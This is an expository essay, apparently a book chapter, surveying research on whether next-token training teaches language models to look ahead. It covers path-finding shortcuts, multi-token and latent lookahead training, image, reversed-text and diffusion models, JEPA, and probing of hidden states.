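Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate the problem with a puzzle that has an easy solution. Several paths, or arms, lead outwards from a central node, and the model must find the one that ends at a given goal. Here is a small example with three arms:

```
           ┌── 12 ── 30 ── 5
start: 7 ──┼── 41 ── 8 ─── 66  (goal)
           └── 19 ── 2 ─── 54
```

The model receives only the nine connections, in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and should answer "7, 41, 8, 66". Within each connection, the node nearer the centre comes first. The path is easiest to find by starting at the goal, because only one connection leads to 66, from 8, and only one leads to 8, from 41. A model that traced the path backwards before writing would have found that 41 comes after 7.

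Teacher forcing turns this puzzle into three separate exercises of very unequal difficulty:

| Node to predict | True nodes the model can see | What it takes to find the node |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7 | Tracing the path back from 66, or comparing all three arms |
| 8 | 7, 41 | Looking up the connection that starts at 41 |
| 66 | 7, 41, 8 | Looking up the connection that starts at 8 |

Transformers quickly learn to look things up in this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Once a model has learned the shortcut, its loss on every node after the first turn is close to zero, so it learns almost nothing more from those nodes and can learn the backward search only from the first turn.

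The first turn is hard to learn because a nearly correct method gets no credit. If one step of the backward search is wrong, the search ends at an arbitrary node and the model does no better than before. Suppose a network could learn any of ten operations at each of four steps. It would have to find the one correct combination among 10,000, with no sign that it was getting closer. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan estimate that the time needed to learn the first turn grows exponentially with the path's length.

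They tested the prediction on a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a newer type of network that is not a transformer. Each learned from 200,000 graphs and then faced new graphs of exactly the same shape. The results for GPT-2 Large were as follows, with the start included in the number of nodes per path:

| Arms | Nodes per path | Picking an arm at random | Ordinary training | Training without the true earlier nodes | Training on the reversed path |
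|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

After ordinary training, GPT-2 Large did no better than picking an arm at random. The other two networks failed in the same way. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks reproduced the training answers perfectly, so the failure was not due to too little training.

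Bachmann and Nagarajan then supplied a randomly chosen first turn. On the same graphs, the models followed the chosen arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the small transformer received the correct first turn, it made almost no mistakes, even on paths of 40 nodes. So the models failed almost entirely at the first turn, and compounding errors contributed very little.

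The last two columns of the table show attempts to fix the problem. In one, the researchers replaced the true earlier nodes with a meaningless dummy token, which forced the model to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large then solved most of the puzzles. It learned the nodes near the goal before those near the start, as we would expect if it was learning to search backwards. But it learned nothing useful on the longest paths or with twenty arms, the small transformer solved only the simplest graphs, and Mamba solved none.

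In the other, the models wrote the path from the goal to the start. This worked almost everywhere, because every step is then a simple lookup. But the method works only if somebody knows beforehand which order makes the problem easy, which is obvious for a puzzle but not for a novel.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first turn, without the rest of the path, and it still did no better than guessing. Training on the later nodes therefore doesn't cause the failure. Those nodes could have helped the model learn the backward search, but the shortcut removes that help.

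The failure is consistent with the theoretical result that the best solution under teacher forcing already looks ahead. Such a solution exists here, but ordinary training doesn't find it, even though the reversed paths show that the networks can learn the individual steps. The contrast with the sine task suggests why. In the sine task, the model can't get the later answers right until it prepares for them, so its errors on those answers keep training it to prepare. In the star-shaped graph, it gets the later nodes right without preparing, so that training signal disappears.

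Bachmann and Nagarajan admit that it is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary writing. They did not test very large models, and they list several ways around the failure, such as earlier practice on step-by-step path-finding. They do offer a conjecture about fiction. In a story, a friend might betray the hero, then reveal as he dies that he was a double agent all along. A model in training can explain the betrayal once both the betrayal and the confession are in the text. It may therefore never learn that the author had to invent the explanation before writing the betrayal. If so, it would write arbitrary twists and force explanations on them afterwards.

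The conjecture is plausible, but a story gives a model more help than the graph does. Authors hint at what is coming, and genres follow conventions, so the early chapters of a novel are at least loosely connected with its ending. A model that learns part of this connection will predict those chapters slightly better, whereas partial learning doesn't improve its prediction of the first turn in the graph.

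### Models that do carry information about later nodes

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They also trained small language models to find paths through graphs, and found information about later nodes in the hidden states even after ordinary next-token training.

They trained a separate network, rather than probes, to compress all the hidden states for the prompt into a single code from a limited set. They did the same for the hidden state from which the model chose each later token. They calculated the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The compression discards a lot of information, so the values mean little in themselves, but comparisons within one task are still informative.

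On sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code was most informative about the first token the model wrote. Ten tokens later, the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth. On the graphs, the mutual information stayed high along the whole path. On paths of four nodes, including the start and goal, the code was even more informative about the third node than about the second, which would make sense if the model worked backwards from the goal.

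Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no middle nodes in common. For the graphs that a model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much the prompt's code revealed about the correct path that the model had not written with how much it revealed about the decoy. A ratio above one suggests that the model distinguished the unused solution from a dead end. They trained the models either on the next token alone or on several upcoming tokens at each position:

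| Path length and training | Paths solved | Information about the unused path, relative to the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes, next token | 92% | 7.60 |
| 4 nodes, several tokens | 88% | 6.29 |
| 6 nodes, next token | 60% | 1.45 |
| 6 nodes, several tokens | 85% | 1.82 |

These results are compatible with the failure on star-shaped graphs. On a path of four nodes, two steps back from the goal are enough to identify the first turn. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected very short paths to be learnable because there are few methods to search through. The failures they reported began at five nodes.

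With six nodes, the model trained only on the next token may not have done much better than guessing. Two of the three paths in each graph were correct, so if all three begin at the start node, a model that picked one at random and followed it would be right two-thirds of the time. The trained model's 60% accuracy therefore looks more like the result of the shortcut than of planning. The ratio of 1.45 is also far below the 7.60 for the short paths.

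A model can also have information about later nodes without having a working plan. The prompt lists every connection in the graph, so a model that only stored the list would have information about every node on the path without having chosen among them. The comparison with the decoy partly addresses this, since the decoy's connections are in the list too. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test whether altering the hidden states changed the model's answer. They show that next-token training can produce hidden states related to later steps, though Bachmann and Nagarajan show that it can still fail to teach a model which step to take first.

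### Training on more than the next token

If the training target is the problem, researchers can change it, for example by using multi-token prediction. The model then has several output units, or heads, that all take the same hidden state as input. One predicts the next token, another the token after that, and so on. After training, developers can remove the extra heads and have the model generate one token at a time as usual. According to *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model with a version of this method in which the predictions build on one another.

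Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that multi-token prediction raised the share of solved paths from 60% to 85% on their longer graphs. It made no clear difference on the shorter ones, where the drop from 92% to 88% was within the variation between runs. It hardly changed how far ahead the models looked on the artificial grammar, and they found no consistent difference in planning between next-token and multi-token training.

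Noci and colleagues go further with a method they call latent lookahead. An ordinary model must output a token before it can move on to the next. In their method, the model pauses at a chosen point and repeatedly feeds its latest hidden state back into itself as if it were another token. This produces a short row of hidden states that stand for the coming tokens, and training compares each one with the true token at that position. The hidden states can attend to one another in both directions, so the model can use its predictions of later tokens to revise its prediction of the next one before writing it.

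Sudoku shows why this might help. Suppose that the first empty cell in a row could be 1 or 3, while a later cell in the same row can only be 3. A model that has to fill in the first cell immediately has no grounds for choosing unless it has already considered the later one. Noci and colleagues tested transformers with only two layers, trained from scratch, on Sudoku, mazes and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about which of two nodes in a network a given starting point leads to. They also tested models that received the same number of dummy "pause" tokens before answering, which provide extra computation but no targets further ahead:

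| Task | Ordinary training | With pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The Sudoku gains are large. The maze result amounts to about six more solved mazes out of 200 and could easily be chance.

Extra computation explains part of the improvement on Sudoku. A variant that ran the same repeated steps without targets for the intermediate ones also beat ordinary training, though by less than the full method. Adding layers alone helped little. An ordinary 32-layer model solved 80.0% of the small Sudokus, hardly more than the two-layer one. Multi-token prediction also helped on Sudoku, but its benefit levelled off as the researchers added more distant tokens, while that of latent lookahead kept growing.

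The method requires more computation, because training needs an additional pass through the network for every step the model looks ahead. It may also make next-token predictions less accurate, because a network has limited capacity and using some of it for distant tokens may leave less for the next one. In principle the two goals need not conflict, since correct next-token probabilities already determine the probabilities of everything that follows. Noci and colleagues measured how many puzzles the models solved, not how well they predicted the next token, so the size of any loss in accuracy remains unknown.

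When the researchers added latent lookahead to existing language models, most of the benefit disappeared. OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, scored 38.0% on a test of school mathematics after ordinary fine-tuning, and 39.0% or 37.9% with latent lookahead, depending on the number of steps. On algebra problems, it scored 24.0% without latent lookahead and 23.0% or 26.8% with it. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gained at most 0.7 percentage points in mathematics and nothing on Sudoku. The researchers trained each of these models only once, so differences of this size may be noise.

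Multi-token prediction is the fairest test of what ordinary next-token training leaves out, because the finished model generates text the same way an ordinary one does. When it solves more of the longer paths, the improvement must come from what it learned, not from extra computation before answering. Ordinary training had evidently missed a solution that the same network could represent. Latent lookahead changes both the training targets and the amount of computation before each answer, so its gains are less specific evidence against next-token training.

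All these gains come from small networks and artificial puzzles. The two-layer models learned the large Sudokus and the mazes from about 3,600 puzzles each, and the small Sudokus from 1,800. With so little data, the additional targets may help simply because they teach the model more per puzzle. Next-token training on far more puzzles might close some of the gap, though the result with 200,000 star-shaped graphs suggests that more examples don't always help.

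The weak results for pretrained models have two possible explanations. Noci and colleagues suggest that these models may already have learned to look ahead implicitly from large amounts of text, which would leave the new method little to add. But they also observe that the models struggled to learn the new skill, and that pause tokens also help much more when models train with them from the beginning. Qwen's Sudoku result favours the second explanation. A model that had already learned to look ahead in a general way should have done well on puzzles where looking ahead helps, but Qwen scored very low both with and without the method.

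## The same kind of training on still images, reversed text and video

Next-token prediction works on any data arranged in a sequence. In text, the sequence loosely follows time, because people usually write and read the earlier words first. But the method doesn't require an order in time, and researchers have also applied it to photographs, whose parts have no such order, and to reversed text. If models learn much the same from such data, then token order does not by itself give a language model a sense of time.

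### Predicting the pixels of a still picture

In 2020, OpenAI applied next-token prediction to still images with a system called Image GPT. Chen, Radford and colleagues describe it in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. They used the code of the language model GPT-2 to train a network on photographs. They shrank each picture, in the simplest case to 32 by 32 pixels, and reduced its colours to a palette of 512. A 32-by-32 picture, read row by row from the top left corner, is then a sequence of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. The network learned to predict each pixel from all the pixels in the rows above and those to its left in the same row, with the same cross-entropy loss as for text.

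OpenAI's *Image GPT* explains why a network trained on pictures without labels might still learn about objects. If it can generate recognisable objects pixel by pixel, it probably also has information about the kinds of objects there are. To test this, Chen and colleagues fitted a linear probe that named the object in a picture from the network's hidden states. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the probe was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a probe on SimCLR, a method designed for images. On the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a network with 6.8 billion parameters reached 72.0%, while SimCLR reached 76.5% with about an eighteenth as many parameters.

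The network learned a lot about objects by predicting later pixels, where "later" only means further down the picture. If it represented a cat's body after seeing only the ears, and this helped it choose the next pixel, that would meet the definition of anticipation used for text. It would also be an ordinary case of completing a partly hidden object. The probe results don't show whether this happened, because Chen and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole picture before fitting the probe.

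They also trained an unordered version, which predicted a randomly hidden 15% of each picture's pixels from the rest. Its probe results were worse, by more than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by six on ImageNet. After further training of the whole network with labels, the difference almost vanished. The ordered version scored 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, and the unordered version scored 98.6% and 66.5%. Some of the difference in probe results may come from the test, since the unordered version had learned from pictures with gaps and had to be tested on them too. Predicting pixels in sequence therefore taught the network little that it couldn't learn by filling gaps. These were small pictures, though, and *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) still described the effect of scale on raw next-pixel prediction as under-explored.

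### Text read backwards

A closer comparison is training on reversed text, where the model learns to predict each token from all the later ones. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess text backwards, one letter at a time. They found this much harder than guessing forwards, but scored only slightly worse.

In theory the scores should be equal, because the chain rule works from either end. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written as in "3 × 4 = 12". In the forward direction, each factor has a probability of 1/9 and the answer is then certain, so the line has a probability of 1/81. In the backward direction, the final 2 has a probability of 12/81, because 12 of the products end in 2. Four of those products are 12, so the 1 has a probability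 of 4/12. The factor 4 then has a probability of 1/4, and the 3 is certain. These probabilities also multiply to 1/81, although the uncertainty is in different places.

Trained networks come close to this equality without reaching it. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in direction, on web text of up to 256 tokens at a time. The table shows how much higher the backward model's loss was:

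| Language | 4.9 million parameters | 22 million | 162 million | 405 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.33% | +0.11% | +0.49% | +0.76% |
| French | +0.15% | +1.49% | +2.07% | +2.65% |

Among the largest models, the forward model typically gave the correct token about 2% more probability than the backward model did in English, and nearly 8% more in French. This small advantage appeared in all the other languages tested, including Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese, and in older types of network as well as transformers. It also grew as the models received longer stretches of text, which suggests that it depends on connections between distant words.

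To explain the difference, Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish the information in a text from the work needed to extract it. It is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from their product, even though the product determines both. They trained the 405-million-parameter network on lines that contained two primes of up to five digits, followed by their product. The losses, summed over the digits of each number, were:

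| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Trained model, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Best possible, backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Trained model, backwards | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The backward model received the product first and predicted the larger prime little better than chance. Given both numbers, it predicted the smaller prime almost perfectly, because that only requires division.

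Ordinary prose contains few prime numbers, so Papadopoulos and colleagues offer another reason why human language would be easier to process forwards. They suggest that people can only teach each other new ways of speaking that are simple changes to what the listener already knows. Listeners process speech forwards, so the changes that survive are simple in that direction. The reverse of a simple operation is usually more complicated, so a backward reader would find the same changes harder to learn. In a test with artificial languages made of bits, forward models did adapt slightly better to such changes. But for the smallest change, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, with margins of error larger than the difference. The explanation is plausible, but it is still a conjecture that real languages developed this way.

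Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, criticise Papadopoulos and colleagues for training a new tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) on reversed text, because forward and backward models then no longer predict the same tokens. This criticism applies only to a control experiment. In the main comparison, Papadopoulos and colleagues cut the text into tokens once and then reversed their order.

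Luo and colleagues trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers, some with the text forwards, some with it backwards and some with it scrambled in the same way for every passage. Forward models again did slightly better than backward ones, and the difference again grew with model size. Models trained on scrambled text did far worse than either. At the largest size, forward models outperformed backward ones by about two-thirds of a standard deviation and scrambled ones by more than two.

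Reversing text keeps every word next to its neighbours, whereas scrambling separates them. A transformer evidently depends heavily on related tokens being near each other and only slightly on which comes first. Luo and colleagues found that the forward and backward models both attended more to adjacent tokens, while models trained on scrambled text spread their attention much more widely in the early and middle layers.

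In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a larger backward model, with 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens, along with a matching forward model. Given the sentence "That is why Mike gave up his job and started his own business", the backward model wrote a story leading up to it, about a man who worked hard at school and had a good job that he didn't want for life. Its training differed from ordinary next-token prediction only in direction, and it learned to fill in what happened earlier.

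On standard tests, the model trained on reversed text did much worse than the forward model. It solved 1.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 16.8%, and 1.2% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 13.4%. These figures exaggerate the effect of direction, because Yin and colleagues reversed the words within each question and each answer but still gave the model the question first. The model was trained on text read from the end, where answers would normally have come before their questions. The researchers acknowledge that such tests may understate what the model can do.

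Yin and colleagues say the backward model has a higher training loss because the earlier words in a text are, on average, more informative about each token than the later words. That can't be true of the information itself, since the chain rule makes the total equal in both directions, as they note. The difference must come from how hard the information is for a network to use, as in the example with primes.

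*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) goes further and concludes from the equality that ordinary pretraining is "direction-blind". This is true of the ideal solution. The paper adds that larger models improve by memorising more two-way statistics, not by recovering the asymmetry of language. But in both studies that varied model size, the forward advantage grew with size, so larger models do learn something that depends on direction.

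### Text in no fixed order

Some language models have no reading direction at all. A masked diffusion model learns from texts in which a random share of the tokens is hidden, and it predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. If t is the share hidden, which training draws at random between 0 and 1, the loss is the average of

(1/t) × Σ −log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

over the random choices, with the sum running over all hidden tokens. To write, the model starts from a fully hidden text, fills in the tokens it is surest of, and repeats the process until nothing is hidden. The loss turns out to equal the average loss of a model that predicts the tokens one at a time in a completely random order. Training of this kind treats every order alike, and "next" has no meaning beyond whichever token comes up next.

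By 2026 such models had become a serious alternative to ordinary language models, though they had not replaced them. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained one with 8 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. It was competitive on several tests with Qwen2.5 7B, an older model of the usual kind. The main attraction of these models is speed, since they can fill in many tokens at once. Google's experimental DiffusionGemma writes about three and a half times as fast as an ordinary Gemma model of the same size but does worse on every quality test, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. The company Inception claims better results for its Mercury 3, which by its own figures beats the small models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a number of tests (iXBT Live, *Inception представила Mercury 3*).

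Training without an order is expensive. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to find out how much more computation a diffusion model needs to predict text as well as an ordinary one. Many diffusion models now write in blocks, going from left to right between blocks but in any order within each. The size of the block thus determines how much of the usual order the model keeps:

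| How the diffusion model writes | Extra computation, standard network | Extra computation, network with separate encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text in any order | 12.8 times | not tested |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 16 tokens | 7.8 times | 6.3 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 5.9 times | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 4.1 times | 3.0 times |

The more left-to-right order Wang and colleagues imposed, the less compute training took. This may be because the order was fixed, rather than because it followed time. A model trained on all orders has to learn to predict each token from any scattered selection of the others, which is a much bigger task than learning one fixed order. A right-to-left order would presumably reduce compute nearly as much. The comparison also judges models by how well they predict text, which can mislead. *Scaling Beyond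 Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that a type of diffusion model solved more school mathematics problems than an ordinary model of the same size, even though it predicted text less well.

Diffusion models write roughly from left to right even when they can fill in tokens in any order. *dQwen3.5* (2026) measured how often four of them, when writing computer programs, filled in the left position of a pair before the right one. A random order would score 0.5 and a strict left-to-right order 1. The models scored between 0.884 and 0.967 over all pairs but only about 0.64 for adjacent positions, so they often filled in neighbouring positions out of order while still moving steadily to the right. Models that never had any left-to-right training also tend to write this way. This may be because the request is to the left of the answer, and a model that starts with the tokens it predicts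 most confidently will start next to the text it already has.

In most tests so far, letting a diffusion model choose the order in which it writes tokens has brought little benefit. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared free and strictly left-to-right writing by the same models on reasoning problems. With one attempt per problem, free order was competitive. With many attempts, left-to-right writing solved more problems, including most of those that free order solved. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found that one diffusion model, SDAR, got its best programming results with strict left-to-right order, scoring 1.9 percentage points higher than with the best free order. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026), as its title indicates, attributes the problem to the rule for choosing which token to write next. A model that always starts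 with the tokens it is surest of postpones the difficult decisions on which the rest depends.

Sudoku is an exception. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a masked diffusion model went from solving under 7% of puzzles to about 90% when it could choose a good order for filling the cells. It beat ordinary models with seven times as many parameters, even though those had been trained on examples written in the order of solution. In Sudoku, the most certain cell is the one to fill first, and it can be anywhere in the grid. As with the star-shaped graphs, the useful order follows the reasoning, which may differ from the order of the finished text.

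### Predicting representations of video

Video records events in the order they happened, so a model trained on it gets information about time directly. Still images lack this information, which was part of Hawkins's complaint about them. But predicting the next frame pixel by pixel is wasteful. When a cyclist rides past a hedge, the cyclist's path is fairly predictable, but far more of the pixels show leaves fluttering unpredictably.

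LeCun's answer, which he set out in 2022, is to predict an abstract representation of what comes next. He calls the design a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has an encoder f, which turns an observation into a vector, and a predictor g, which tries to predict the vector of the next observation. In the version given by *Predictive Closure* (2026), the loss is

L = average of ‖g(f(xₜ)) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖² + λR

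Here xₜ is the observation at time t, and the first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors. The encoder can reduce this distance by omitting the leaves from its vectors and keeping the cyclist's position and speed. It could also reduce the distance to zero by giving every observation the same vector, but the predictions would then be useless. The term R penalises this collapse, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

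LeCun also wants the predictor to account for what the system is about to do, so that the system can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. He thinks next-token prediction will not teach a model to do this.

Researchers often train a JEPA by hiding parts of its input. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for still images. One encoder receives a picture with some patches missing, and another receives the complete picture. The predictor is given the first encoder's output and the position of a missing patch, and is trained to predict the vector that the second encoder gives to that patch. Training does not adjust the second encoder to make its vectors easier to predict, which helps prevent a collapse.

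Meta's video models V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 extend this to clips, dividing them into patches that each have a position in the frame and a time. The method is close to Image GPT's unordered version, except that the model predicts a vector for each hidden patch instead of a colour. The hidden patches don't have to come later than the visible ones, so a model can fill in the middle of a ball's flight from its beginning and end. To do this well it must learn how things move, but it doesn't necessarily have to predict later events from earlier ones.

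Surprise in a trained model of this kind can be measured as the distance between the vector it predicted for the next part of a clip and the vector it computes once that part arrives. Researchers can use this measure to adapt a test from infant psychology. They show the model pairs of clips that are alike except that one is physically impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball is there in one clip and gone in the other. The model passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible clip, so guessing would give 50%. An empty floor is normal in a single frame, so the model can pass only by connecting the frames. However, vanishing balls are also rare in ordinary video, so greater surprise may reflect unfamiliarity rather than a grasp of what is impossible. Clips with new kinds of objects and scenes are therefore more informative.

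A model can take video as input and still ignore the order of the frames in much of it. Shuffling the frames is a simple way to check. If a model that names the action in a clip recognises swimming equally well after a shuffle, it is probably recognising the pool, as an image classifier could. But it needs the order to tell someone opening a door from someone closing it, so its accuracy on such clips should fall to chance when the frames are shuffled.

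Predicting a single vector also has a drawback when several things could happen next. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and the encoder represents these outcomes as +1 and −1. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0, which represents neither outcome and always has a squared error of 1. The encoder can reduce this error to 0.01 by representing the outcomes as +0.1 and −0.1, but then the representation hardly distinguishes left from right. A language model avoids this problem because it can give each outcome a probability of 0.5.

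*The JEPA Paradox in Language* argues that this makes the method a poor fit for text. Predicting an average works when the average is similar to the likely outcomes, as it may be for the texture of a missing patch of grass. But sentences can often continue in distinct ways, and the average of "yes" and "no" is not a useful prediction. The same argument applies to video whenever several distinct futures are possible, which is when foresight matters most.

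### Good predictions without the rule behind them

With any kind of data, a model can predict a sequence well without learning what produces it. Someone who has recorded a planet's position every night for one full orbit can predict the next orbit by copying the record. The predictions would be very accurate without any understanding of gravity, but they would fail if a passing star disturbed the planet. Only a test under changed conditions can show whether a predictor understands gravity, because copying the record also works on more of the same data.

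The experiment with prime numbers is a real case where we know the rule. The forward model's loss of 4.55 on the product means it typically gave the correct answer, with all its digits, a probability of about 1%. A model that knew which numbers are products of two such primes, but ignored the primes in front of it, would typically have given it about one in 46 million. The network had therefore learned a lot about how products depend on their factors, but it hadn't learned multiplication, which would have brought the loss to zero. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect larger models with longer training to learn it eventually.

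Other networks recover more of the situation behind their data. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) cites OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on its hidden states recovered the whole board with over 99% accuracy. This is strong evidence that next-token training can produce a representation of a situation that the tokens only imply. But the position of the pieces, like a belief state, only summarises the past, and a player who anticipates must also work out where the game could go.

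### From tokens to latent states by degrees

Dubois uses such results to argue against a sharp division between language models and the world models that LeCun wants. He defines a world model as a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. By this definition, a language model is a very restricted world model in which the state is the text so far, the only possible action is to add a token, and the next state is the longer text.

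This is formally correct but shows little, because by the same reasoning a program that only counts how often "an" follows a given opening would also be a world model. The transition function only appends a token, so it predicts nothing about the world. Everything the model has learned is in its choice of which token to add, and Dubois himself notes that the model acts as both the world and the agent.

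His other argument is more useful. He arranges existing training methods in a series, each of which moves a little further from ordinary next-token prediction:

| Method | What the model learns to predict | What it learns from, according to Dubois |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The exact next token | Ordinary text |
| Multi-token prediction | Several exact upcoming tokens | Ordinary text |
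| Future-summary prediction | A compressed description of the text that follows | Ordinary text with some preparation |
| Next-latent prediction | The model's own next hidden state | Ordinary text |
| JEPA | A representation of a later observation, given an action | Recordings of actions and their results |

A future summary can be a list of the words that will occur, or a representation taken from a model that reads the text backwards. Dubois reports that training models to predict such summaries improved mathematics and reasoning in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The first four methods can all use the roughly 10 trillion tokens of text on the internet. Dubois estimates that recordings of actions and their results, which the last method needs, provide only about a billion examples, and concludes that the main divide is between the first four methods and the last.

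That break is less sharp than he suggests. The JEPA losses in *Predictive Closure* and *The JEPA Paradox in Language* contain no actions, so a JEPA can learn from ordinary video or even photographs. It needs recorded actions only to predict the results of its own actions, and a language model would need them for that too.

The two ends of the series also have more in common mathematically than their names suggest. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) claims that the next-token loss has the form of a JEPA. A language model computes a vector h for the text so far and compares it with a vector w for each token in the vocabulary. Its loss when the next token is y is

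−log p(y | text so far) = −h · w_y + log Σⱼ exp(h · wⱼ)

The first part is low when h points towards the vector of the token that follows, much as a JEPA's error is low when its prediction is close to the target. The other part keeps the token vectors from collapsing into a single vector. If they did, the model would give every token equal probability, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 its loss would be 10.8, far above that of any trained model. In a JEPA without a penalty for collapse, the same collapse would reduce the loss to zero.

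Methods that share this form can still teach different things. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that latent prediction and next-token prediction score different objects, and that each can fail where the other succeeds. A collapsed latent predictor makes no error on its vectors but can do no better on tokens than guess by their overall frequency. Conversely, a language model's final step ignores some directions of the hidden state, so a model's hidden states could drift in those directions with no effect on its loss, even if it predicted every next token perfectly. The drift is harmless as long as the model writes out each token and reads it back. It may matter for newer designs that compute several steps ahead on hidden states alone, because predicting tokens well doesn't guarantee that those steps will stay accurate.

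## Looking inside trained language models for words not yet written

Researchers have used probes and interventions to look for later words in the hidden states of trained language models. The probes have mostly found information about words only a short distance ahead, with rhyme as the main exception. The interventions show that some models select a word before writing it and choose the preceding words to fit it, usually over short distances.

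### Reading later words from a hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much information a single hidden state contains about the tokens after the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, continues with "New York City". The researchers took the hidden state at "in" and tried to recover "York" from it without the rest of the sentence.

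Their best method used GPT-J's own later layers, rather than a linear probe, to decode the hidden state. They copied the state into the model while it processed an unrelated prompt, which they had tuned to help those layers extract as much of the state's content as possible. This recovered the token after next in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on how often tokens follow each other.

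That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Pal and colleagues tested it only where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which tends to happen in the more predictable parts of a text. The tuned prompt also included the true next token, which can make the following one easy to guess, as "New" does for "York". Accuracy was 26% where GPT-J had given its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where it had given more than 90%. Much of what the method recovered was probably the rest of a familiar name or a long word already begun.

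In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on three open models to predict the token each model would write up to eight places later. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five guesses. In ordinary text, accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline that used only word frequency.

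However, the probes could have missed something. They were trained on 1,000 passages, or roughly 100,000 tokens, which is fewer than the 128,000 to 262,000 entries in the models' vocabularies. A model might also represent the topic of the next sentence without representing its exact eighth token.

### How far ahead a chain of reasoning is visible

A model might prepare more when it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, because the steps have to lead to an answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on twelve sets of problems. They used Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same problems by reinforcement learning. They trained small networks to take the hidden state at each token of the reasoning and predict the coming tokens, the total length of the reasoning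 and the final answer.

In a task called Parity, the model must say whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. Both models solved it by counting through the list. When they had counted all but the last digit in the list, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.5 for guessing. After the last digit, this rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model.

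Transformers have difficulty computing parity in a single pass, so we wouldn't expect a probe to find the answer at the start. Just before the end, however, the model has a running count and only one digit left to check, which is already in the prompt. Even there, the probe found no sign that the model had computed the answer one step early.

On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often detect an answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning. But these answers were less accurate than those the model gave when it had to reply immediately, without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a rough impression of the answer, not the result of reasoning the model has already planned. Still, when the researchers let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning wherever the probe detected an early answer with high confidence, the model did so on 16.2%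 of the commonsense questions and none of the parity problems, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

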